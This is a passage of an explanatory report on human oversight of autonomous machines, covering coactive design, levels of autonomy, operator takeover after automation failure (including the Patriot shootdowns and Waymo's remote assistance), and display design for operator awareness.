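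Participants had a clearer preference. In *RT4T*, a later account of the experiment, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report that 63% thought their team performed best with the third version, and only 17% chose the fourth. People who preferred the third version said it was predictable and left them in control. Some also cited its low burden, although the fourth version required fewer commands.

Because the researchers deliberately left out support for coordination, the experiment can't separate the effects of autonomy from the effects of the partner's silence. A fully autonomous partner that announced "I'm getting the red block" might have avoided most of the duplicated work.

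### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

IHMC used coactive design in a much harder setting, the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, set up the competition to encourage work on robots for disaster response. In the first phase, held in simulation in 2013, 26 teams remotely operated a humanoid robot called Atlas. It had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, attach a hose to a pipe, and open a valve. Every command or image was delayed by at least half a second, and teams lost credit for using too much bandwidth.

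DARPA intended the bandwidth limits to encourage autonomy, but IHMC accepted the penalty so that its operator could stay involved. The team left recognizing the hose to the operator, since a person could do that easily. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly moved out of line and the operator dragged it back. But nobody could correct a stumble with a half-second delay, so the team put a large effort into making the robot walk reliably.

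IHMC's attempt to automate the grasp shows how the table can expose a bad design choice. The team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. The replay often failed because the robot couldn't always position its hand correctly or check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to do either. Replaying the grasp one step at a time let the operator spot errors but not fix them. In the final version, the operator could preview, change, repeat or skip each step.

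Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 such scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. Having several ways to do the same thing also helped. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by positioning virtual arms on the screen, but the other 1% required control of individual joints. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

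IHMC won this phase with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, which fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that IHMC's advantage was in recovering from problems.

Later phases used a physical Atlas:

| Phase | IHMC's place | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (2013) | First | 12 falls |
| Trials (2013) | Second | A fall during the valve task; no points on the ladder |
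| Finals (2015) | Second | Two falls on the first day |

During the valve task at the trials, the robot had to squat, which pushed its knees to the limit of their strength. The operators knew this, and knew the right knee was faulty, but forgot to make the robot stand before it walked. The knee collapsed. On the first day of the finals, the robot fell while stepping down from a cinder block because the team hadn't realized this step required a different posture. It fell again on the stairs, where the team was rushing and the software had a bug. The next day it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. According to The Robot Report, only three of the 23 teams in the finals completed all eight.

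A warning about the knees or the step down might have prevented two of these falls. Coactive design is supposed to uncover this kind of soft support, but using the method doesn't guarantee that designers will notice every dependency. For the finals, IHMC added a human co-pilot with a checklist based on earlier mistakes. The co-pilot joined the main operator and two planners, so four people worked with one robot.

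The competition is also weak evidence for the method because the teams differed in many other ways. IHMC says another major reason for its success was that it had built its software so that one program could fail and restart without bringing down the robot. Close human involvement wasn't unique to coactive design either. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for the valve task built around a team of operators who traded control with the robot.

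Coactive design allows a robot to be highly autonomous. After the finals, IHMC gave Atlas more autonomous behaviors, such as finding and picking up balls, and built communication with the operator into each one. If the robot planned a bad footstep, the operator could pause it, correct that step and let it continue.

### The dispute over levels

In 2012, the critics of levels gained support from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Its task force on autonomy recommended that the department abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force found that people often misread Sheridan's scale. They take it to mean that the levels are successive stages of technical difficulty, or that a whole vehicle operates at one level, when a single mission can mix several.

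The board mainly objected to using levels as a basis for development plans. A program that aims to move a drone from level 4 to level 7 may spend its money on removing approvals when the operators' real problem is that they can't see what the drone is doing. The objection doesn't apply to a researcher who changes the level of one function and measures the effect on the operator.

Bradshaw and colleagues go further, arguing that levels don't always have a clear order, that one level can cover very different kinds of work, and that a level gives an engineer too little guidance about what to build. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, a recent paper, supports the last point. It treats levels of autonomy as descriptions of how people and machines collaborate, and looks elsewhere for concrete requirements. But it also passes over a framework organized around properties such as observability,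 because that framework's requirements are intentionally generic. It starts instead from a NASA standard with specific categories, such as notifying people of a mode change. Telling a programmer to "make the robot observable" is not much more useful than saying "build it to level 6" until someone has filled in the table.

Mica Endsley, Christopher Wickens and David Kaber, who have all studied levels experimentally, defended them in a 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They argued that levels still help predict how automation will affect people, for example that more automation tends to help in routine work but hurt when it fails. Designers can use these predictions to compare options before building anything. Endsley maintained that the level of automation is still a central design decision, since someone has to decide how much the machine will do,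 however well it communicates. Kaber acknowledged weaknesses in the existing scales but wanted to improve the models rather than abandon them.

The Blocks World experiment gives defenders of levels some support. Johnson and colleagues ranked their four partners partly by Sheridan and Verplank's levels, and the ranking correctly predicted both the falling burden and the loss of awareness. Designers couldn't learn from the ranking how to restore that awareness, which is what an interdependence table is for. They can therefore use both, with levels helping them predict a problem and the table helping them solve it.

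Critics and defenders of levels of autonomy disagree about whether the level matters once a machine is easy to observe, predict and direct. A new version of the Blocks World experiment could investigate this by testing each of the four partners in two forms, one silent and one that shares its plans and accepts corrections. If awareness and errors were about the same at every level with the communicative partners, the critics would be right that poor support for coordination had caused the trouble. If people still lost track of the most autonomous partner, the defenders would be right that the level has an effect of its own. The partners would have to fail in some trials to test whether the person is ready to take over.

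A separate experiment would have to test the design methods. Researchers could randomly assign engineering teams to use levels of autonomy, an interdependence table or both, with the same robot, budget and deadline. Before testing, each team would predict where its system would fail. Operators who hadn't helped build the systems would then use them on unfamiliar tasks. If the teams with tables predicted more of the failures and built systems that recovered from them more often, the extra analysis would be worthwhile.

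## Whether a person can take over when automation fails

Most designs described so far leave the hardest cases to the operator. Skeptics argue that people are least able to help in these cases, because automation has kept them out of practice and unaware of what the system is doing. Their argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a paper in which Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined automated industrial plants.

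### How monitoring weakens the operator

An experienced plant operator can change the output of a process with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only monitored for years may control the process like a beginner. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own bad correction. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary manual control because it usually happens when something has gone wrong.

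Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace this. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing before taking control. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to react to a sudden alarm has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

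Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller can hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve further. The level starts to drop only when the valve is fully open.

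If designers automated a decision because a computer can make it faster and consider more factors, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

More training helps, but operators of the most reliable systems may need the most, because they get the least practice on the job. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for those faults has to teach general strategies.

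Bainbridge's recommendations for when a person should take over depend on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can run untended for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. When the time available is between seconds and several minutes, operators can give themselves more time by using responses they have practiced until they are automatic.

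### Experiments on recovery

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They gave people an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules, to help with a navigation task. They varied how much control each person kept, then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people switching from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution.

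The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Its researchers, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a task or takes on a later stage of it, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

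For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, then ranked people's results with each version. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

| Measure | Average tau as automation increases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
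| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 12 |

The first three trends were statistically significant, but the fall in workload was just short of significance. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyzed information with automation that also helped choose what to do. In those experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A likely explanation is that people who still have to choose an action keep thinking about the situation.

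That −0.90 deserves some caution, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so it can show that people usually recover less well when more advanced automation fails, but not how much worse they do.

The meta-analysis is also not well suited to finding a best level in the middle, because tau can detect only a steady rise or fall. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels, and its tau for recovery was close to zero. This could mean that the level made no difference, or that recovery was best at a middle level. The meta-analysis therefore gives little support to the rule that medium automation is best, but doesn't refute it either.

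Worse recovery isn't always a reason to automate less. Suppose more automation gains b in each hour that it works, loses an extra L in each hour that it fails, and has a probability p of failing in any given hour. It is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × b > p × L, or p < b / (b + L)

If b is 1 and L is 500, the extra automation is a net benefit as long as it fails less than once in 501 hours. But Bainbridge's argument implies that L isn't fixed. As failures become rarer, operators get less practice, and each failure may do more harm.

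### Nuclear crews who didn't show the trade-off

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and most of the tasks were far simpler than running a power plant. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the results apply to professionals. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they described how they became disillusioned with this kind of modelling over the course of simulator studies that began in 1997.

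In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the system that relieves excess pressure using a computerized aid, which had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. In some trials, a valve failed to close. Crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure.

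These results appear to contradict the meta-analysis, but the two bodies of evidence differ in several ways.

| | Most experiments in the meta-analysis | Nuclear simulator study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | Licensed crews |
| Work | Simplified tasks | Realistic plant procedures |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Performance while everything worked | Measured | Not measured |

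The type of failure matters most. Wickens and colleagues point out that the valve failed while the aid kept working. A more capable aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The researchers would have had to switch the aid off unexpectedly or make it recommend a wrong step to find out whether crews depended on it. Similarly, closing a road wouldn't show how well drivers manage without a navigation app if the app already knew about the closure.

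Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness, for which crews judged how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. When the researchers asked crews directly about being out of the loop, crews did report that it got worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because performance hadn't changed.

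The study was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If eight crews work under two conditions, a standard test will detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 23% of the time, and an 80% chance would take about 34 crews. A study this size could easily miss a real loss in failure handling, though the small sample can't explain why measured awareness went up.

The critics' position still has some merit. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Professional crews train for failures and check each other's work, and either practice could protect them. In a separate reply, Jamieson and Skraaning go further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one can't predict performance in the other. If they are right, their own findings from a nuclear plant are also hard to apply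 to an aircraft or a car.

The skeptics have since questioned what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to challenge definitions that are too narrow. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows the problem with such definitions. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected as its designers intended. The pilots had to take over suddenly in a confusing situation, and they lost control. A definition that excludes such cases would miss much of what worries the skeptics.

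Better displays might reduce the loss of awareness, but *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found no such benefit when the automation carried out procedures itself.

### Takeover times in cars

Driving studies measure more directly how quickly people take over. In conditional automation, the car drives and the driver can do something else, but must take over when the car signals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond by steering, braking or otherwise taking control. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

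A driver can have their hands on the wheel without understanding the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' relative speeds. They stopped getting better at placing the cars after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

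Drivers take even longer to steer steadily. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their lane position after the automation switched off.

At 100 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 75 meters in 2.7 seconds and about 550 meters in 20 seconds. A driver who takes over in the average time may therefore have to choose between braking and changing lanes long before they can judge how fast the car behind is approaching. Fast responses in urgent situations aren't entirely reassuring either, because a driver can quickly do the wrong thing.

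Most of these studies used simulators, where people face no real danger and usually expect to have to take over at some point. Real drivers may go months without a takeover request, and they may stop paying attention even when the system requires them to supervise it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe the evidence on this as mixed, with some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road. Their meta-analysis covers workload, glances and side activities but not takeover times.

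### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two incidents in the Iraq War show that a formal right to intervene can achieve little without time and independent information. On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The operators requested identification electronically, got no reply, and fired. They had about one minute to decide.

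A British board of inquiry found several causes. The system's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked its own communications equipment, so its crew couldn't see the wider airspace picture. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

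Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile. A Defense Science Board task force concluded that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

The crew that fired on the Tornado could have held fire, but nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check. Holding fire wasn't clearly safe either, because a real missile might have killed them. A crew with one minute and no other source of information may approve whatever the system recommends, so requiring approval before firing may add less safety over allowing only a veto than the ten-level scale suggests.

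### Machines that stop and ask

In an alternative design, the machine has to reach a safe state by itself, and people help it decide what to do next. A late answer then delays the machine but shouldn't cause a crash. This extends Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown. It suits road vehicles, which can usually pull over, but aircraft have no equivalent of pulling over.

Driverless vehicle companies have adopted versions of this design. When US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff in February 2026, the truck company Aurora replied that its vehicles must stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora's remote staff can suggest what to do but can't steer or brake. Tesla is an exception because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10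 miles per hour.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the largest test of this approach. Its remote agents answer questions when asked rather than watching the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstruction that it might drive around, it sends a question to a pool of agents, where one with the right training can answer it. The car keeps driving or waits in the meantime, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves most questions before an agent replies. The software can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one example, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. If the connection fails, the car looks for somewhere to pull over.

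The letter describes one tool for moving a car directly. It lets a specially trained agent remotely move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Roughly half of the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. By November 30, the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless cars, and Waymo recalled all of them that month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

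This arrangement avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Agents don't have to watch a screen where nothing happens, and they answer questions often enough to stay in practice. But they still join each situation partway through, and three kinds of trouble have shown the design's limits.

**Many cars can request help at once.** A staff that is more than large enough on an ordinary day can fall behind when one event affects the whole fleet. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per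 request, so that together they answer 140 a minute. If 600 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits more than four minutes for an answer.

A stopped car can also endanger other people. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the blackout and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a technology law center, suggested that agents might have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each one separately. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

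**The person can give the wrong answer.** In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote agent to say whether the bus had active signals. The agent said no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, reported that six vehicles passed the bus in total and that nobody crashed. The car had stopped safely by itself, and the agent's mistake led it to drive on when it should have stayed put.

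In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey's office reasonably uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection was to blame. But the NTSB placed the agent in Michigan, where Waymo requires a license. A typical signal from Waymo's US centers takes about 0.15 seconds, much less time than a person needs to look at a scene and answer. A more likely problem is that agents have only a few seconds to understand a situation they have just joined.

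**The car may not detect that it needs help.** In November 2026, California regulators intervened after repeated incidents in freeway construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Rivers reports that the recalls later that month concerned cars that had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a car doesn't recognize that a lane is closed, nothing prompts it to stop or request help, and no one is watching continuously who might notice. Monitoring by an operator was a poor safeguard, but this design removes it and relies on the car to detect its own mistakes.

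Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. This is evidence that the whole system works well, but it doesn't show how much remote agents contribute. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A larger simulator study could resolve much of the disagreement over professional operators. Crews would use the same aid at different degrees of automation. In some trials the plant would fail, and in others the aid would shut down or recommend a wrong step. Researchers would pause the simulation to ask crews for the current readings and their importance. If crews with more automation handled plant failures well but aid failures badly, both sides would have been right about the failures they studied. If crews handled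 both kinds of failure equally well at every degree of automation, the lumberjack effect would probably not apply to trained crews. Since 34 or more licensed crews are hard to find, researchers would have to pool results from several simulators.

Such a study would still not capture the slow decline in skill that Bainbridge described, because a few days in a simulator can't reproduce years of monitoring. Plants could assign some operators to regular manual practice and compare them with colleagues who only monitor, testing both groups with unexpected faults every few months. If practice preserved operators' skills, the remedy would be a better training schedule. If their skills declined despite practice, there would be a much stronger case for systems that can reach a safe state without them.

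Driverless-car companies already have most of the necessary data. They would need to publish how often an agent's answer changes what a car does, how often that answer is wrong, how long cars wait during a citywide emergency, and how often a car makes a serious mistake without asking for help. The last figure matters most for comparing the two designs, because a person watching the car might catch a mistake that a person waiting for a question would miss.

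## What operators need to know about the past, the present and the future

A person who takes control of an autonomous machine usually joins partway through and has to work out from a screen what is happening. Dorais and colleagues wanted the crew of their Mars base to be able to do this without constant monitoring. The crew would need prominent alerts and a summary they could scan quickly. They would also need easy access to current readings, recent activity and configuration changes, so that anyone responding to an alert could get oriented quickly.

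In an imagined day at the base, the crew start by reviewing how the life-support systems performed overnight. Later, a robot inspects the plants. It alerts the crew to abnormal readings and puts the rest in a report to read when they have time. Much of the difficulty in designing such a system is deciding what the crew must be told immediately and what can wait for the report.

### Catching up on the past

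Someone returning to a static task, such as programming a video recorder, mainly has to remember what they were doing, but someone returning to a team of drones also has to find out what happened while they were away. This is harder than it seems because people often miss even obvious changes in a scene if something hides the moment of change, an effect called change blindness.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested whether replaying the missed period at high speed helps people recover from an interruption. In a simulation of naval air defense, 35 people watched a map of about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning toward their ship. Five times in each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Each person used one of five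 displays.

| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | Many misses; 17 seconds to report a change seen live, 23 after an interruption |
| Plain replay | A replay at 20 times normal speed | About as many misses as with no aid; 32 seconds to report a change after an interruption |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Fewer misses than with no aid |
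| Markers | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors |
| Change table | A list of changes, linked to the map | No misses, fewest errors, and reports 57% faster than with no aid |

People with markers knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. The table showed both. Plain replay took time to watch, and people still had to spot each change themselves. They used it more than 30 times per scenario anyway. St. John and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own powers of observation.

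The table depended on software that could already identify significant changes. In a real system, designers have to specify those changes in advance, and an event that nobody thought of won't appear in the list.

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) suspected that replay had done badly because people couldn't choose what to replay. They built a timeline with an icon for each event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was when the event happened, and in one version people could also play back a stretch of time. Nine students supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time. Those with a timeline detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those with only a message log. Recovery times did not differ significantly. Scott and colleagues also report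 better decisions in simple situations, but the p-value of 0.102 is just above the lenient threshold of 0.1 they used.

With so few participants, the study is more useful for its observations. In one situation, a dangerous area appeared on a drone's route and drifted south while the operator was away. The current map showed where the danger was, but the operator needed the history to see that the drone should go around the north side. Participants also found the timeline cluttered. They relied mostly on the icons for threats and targets, which mattered for the mission, and used the drone status icons mainly to fill in a report afterward. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the summary to events relevant to the operator's goals.

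### When a change list becomes a distraction

St. John's participants only had to look for changes, whereas most operators have other work. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) describes a similar table in a simulation where 51 students also had to classify aircraft and shoot down hostile ones. Students with the table missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, not a significant difference. Those with the table also let more hostile aircraft hit their ship and reported a higher mental load. But when another 39 students only had to detect changes, the same table made them faster and more accurate.

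Poor filtering may partly explain this. The table in the 2005 experiment listed only significant changes and made a sound for each. The later table listed every change without a sound, and 25 of the 33 changes in each scenario were unimportant. It still helped people with attention to spare, but the study didn't test whether a filtered table would have helped the busy group.

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) interrupted 62 students for 24 seconds at a time in the same kind of simulation (*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*). Students with no aid took 2.1 seconds to resume work, those with a change table took 2.6, and those with a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship took 3.0. An interruption could affect decision speed and eye movements for up to a minute.

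However, the aids had little chance to be useful in this experiment. To isolate the effect of the break, the researchers made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption, so people missed nothing critical. The result shows the drawback of an extra panel on a busy screen, but not how useful a history is when something important has happened. A history that opens when the operator returns and closes once they have caught up might avoid some of that drawback.

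### Estimating awareness from eye movements

If a machine could detect what its operator had missed, it would need to explain only that. Eye tracking is one way to estimate what the operator has missed, though the two-robot method described earlier was right only 74% of the time. The air-defense studies suggest why such estimates are difficult.

Eye movements can show when someone is searching only a small part of a screen. In a study by Hodgetts and colleagues, students moved their gaze between areas of the screen 2.7 times on average in the first three seconds after an interruption without an aid, but only about twice with one. With an aid, they mostly looked back at the center of the radar, and spent only 4% to 6% of those seconds looking at the aid itself.

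People can look at something without noticing it. In the multitasking experiment in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, students looked at nearly 90% of the critical changes within 15 seconds, including some that they failed to act on. The change table made this kind of failure more common. A machine can reasonably infer that an operator hasn't read a written warning they never looked at, but it can't infer that they understood a warning just because they looked at it.

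How long someone looks is a better clue to whether they noticed a change. Without the table, students looked at a changed aircraft for an average of 1.7 seconds when they detected the change and 0.7 seconds when they missed it. With the table, they spent 1.1 seconds on changes they missed, counting both the map and the table. Software calibrated on the display without the table might therefore overestimate awareness when the table is present. Detection also causes some of the extra looking time, because a person who spots a hostile aircraft keeps looking at it while dealing with it.

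### The present: status, control and mode confusion

To act safely, an operator needs to know what the machine is doing, whether it is working properly, who controls each function and which commands are available. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* collects 361 requirements from standards and research, 35 of which concern the visibility of the system's status. One from the US Federal Aviation Administration is that the system must indicate whether a person or the machine should perform a particular operation at a specific time.

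Without that information, an operator may suffer mode confusion, which means believing the machine is in one mode when it is in another, and give a command that would be right in the mode they have in mind. Suppose a rover's control stick moves the camera while the rover drives itself, but moves the wheels once a crew member has taken over. A crew member who thinks the stick still controls the camera might push it forward to look at a rock and drive the rover into it.

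The risk of confusion is greater when the machine changes modes by itself, because the operator has no memory of choosing the new one. Confusion can also arise without named modes. Some people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment followed the robot's movements without realizing that it had taken control.

Displaying the name of the mode in a corner of the screen is a weak remedy, since people can look at a label without taking it in. A separate stick for the camera would remove this confusion. If one stick must do both jobs, the screen could highlight the part it will move and gray out any command the rover would currently reject. NASA's standard also calls for the machine to tell the operator about mode changes in safety-critical operations. Software can also check the person's work against the machine's state. At the Mars base, the water system would alert a crew member who started to remove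 a wick from the evaporator while the evaporator was still on.

Better information about the present can make an operator's work easier without improving the results. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, had people search a mock disaster site with a robot that could drive itself or accept remote control. The participants also had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In one of two trials, the screen displayed scores for signs of human activity, radiation, and noise in the robot's laser sensor. Among the 14 people whose data the researchers analyzed, the scores reduced reported workload and the time people took to change the robot's level of autonomy, but did not significantly increase the number of victims found.

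Even the positive results are tentative. A warning sound accompanied each rise in a score and may have prompted the faster switching. Ruan and colleagues also tested 12 measures without adjusting for the number of tests. A standard adjustment would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and none of the differences would meet it.

### The future: forecasts and coming handovers

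At the Mars base, crew members could use simulations to predict the effects of a change, such as how much food and oxygen they would get from planting ten trays of wheat and five of rice, and how much water the plants would need. The same simulations can help detect current faults. If turning on a heater warms the simulated room but not the real one, the heater or the temperature sensor may be broken. Dorais and colleagues also wanted the crew to see the differences between a new plan and the old one highlighted, which is quicker than rereading the whole plan.

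Forecasts can mislead if they leave out uncertainty. Suppose a rover has 40% of its battery left and 300 meters to drive back to base. It uses between 6% and 9% of the battery per 100 meters, depending on the ground, and it stops driving when the battery falls to 15%, to keep its radio working. A forecast based on average use would show it reaching base with 17.5% left, which looks safe. On the worst ground, though, it would stop about 22 meters short.

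This forecast concerns authority as well as the battery, because at 15% the crew member can no longer make the rover drive. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, published in July 2026, draws on interviews with five experts, several of whom stressed shared awareness. It concludes that human-robot teams need to anticipate shifts in responsibility and control as well as drops in performance, but acknowledges that its own taxonomy doesn't fully capture this. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* similarly lists changes of authority among the things that robots and people should communicate to each other.

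A warning of a handover also has to come early enough. The taxonomy requires a warning of a coming failure to allow for the time the user needs to adjust. If a crew member needs two minutes to get to a workstation and one minute to understand the situation, a rover moving at 5 centimeters per second has to send the warning at least 9 meters before it reaches the obstacle. If it can't detect obstacles that far ahead, it should stop before asking for help.

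### One alert for a rover

An alert from the same rover could cover all of this in a few lines:

> The rover stopped at 14:32 because the slope ahead is too steep. You have until 14:50 to choose a route. Since 13:50, the rover has driven 150 m and found the southern route blocked by soft sand. It is now parked safely with 40% battery. The rover controls the wheels and you control the camera. You can approve a route or drive manually. The northern detour and return is 300 m and would leave 13–22% battery, but driving stops at 15%. Going straight back is 200 m and would leave 22–28%. If you don't answer by 14:50, the rover will take over the camera and go straight back.

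The line about the past includes the soft sand because the sand explains why the rover isn't suggesting the southern route. Everything else since 13:50 can stay in a log that the crew member opens if necessary. The line about the present lists the wheels and the camera separately, which should prevent the confusion over the control stick. The forecast gives ranges, so the crew member can see that the detour might strand the rover. It also includes a coming change of control, so the crew member won't be surprised to lose the camera at 14:50.

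Reading the whole message takes about half a minute. That is fine for a parked rover with an 18-minute deadline, but a driver who has to take over a moving car could use only something like the first line. The rest would have to be on display already, or wait until the car was safe.

### A model of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known model of what an intelligent machine should display. They adapted the three levels of Endsley's situation awareness to describe what an operator needs to know about the machine.

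| Level | What the display provides | Example from the rover alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed actions | It is parked and offers two routes |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The slope is too steep and sand blocks the south |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty | The detour would leave 13–22% battery |

In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate kinds of information that a designer can combine as needed. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning.

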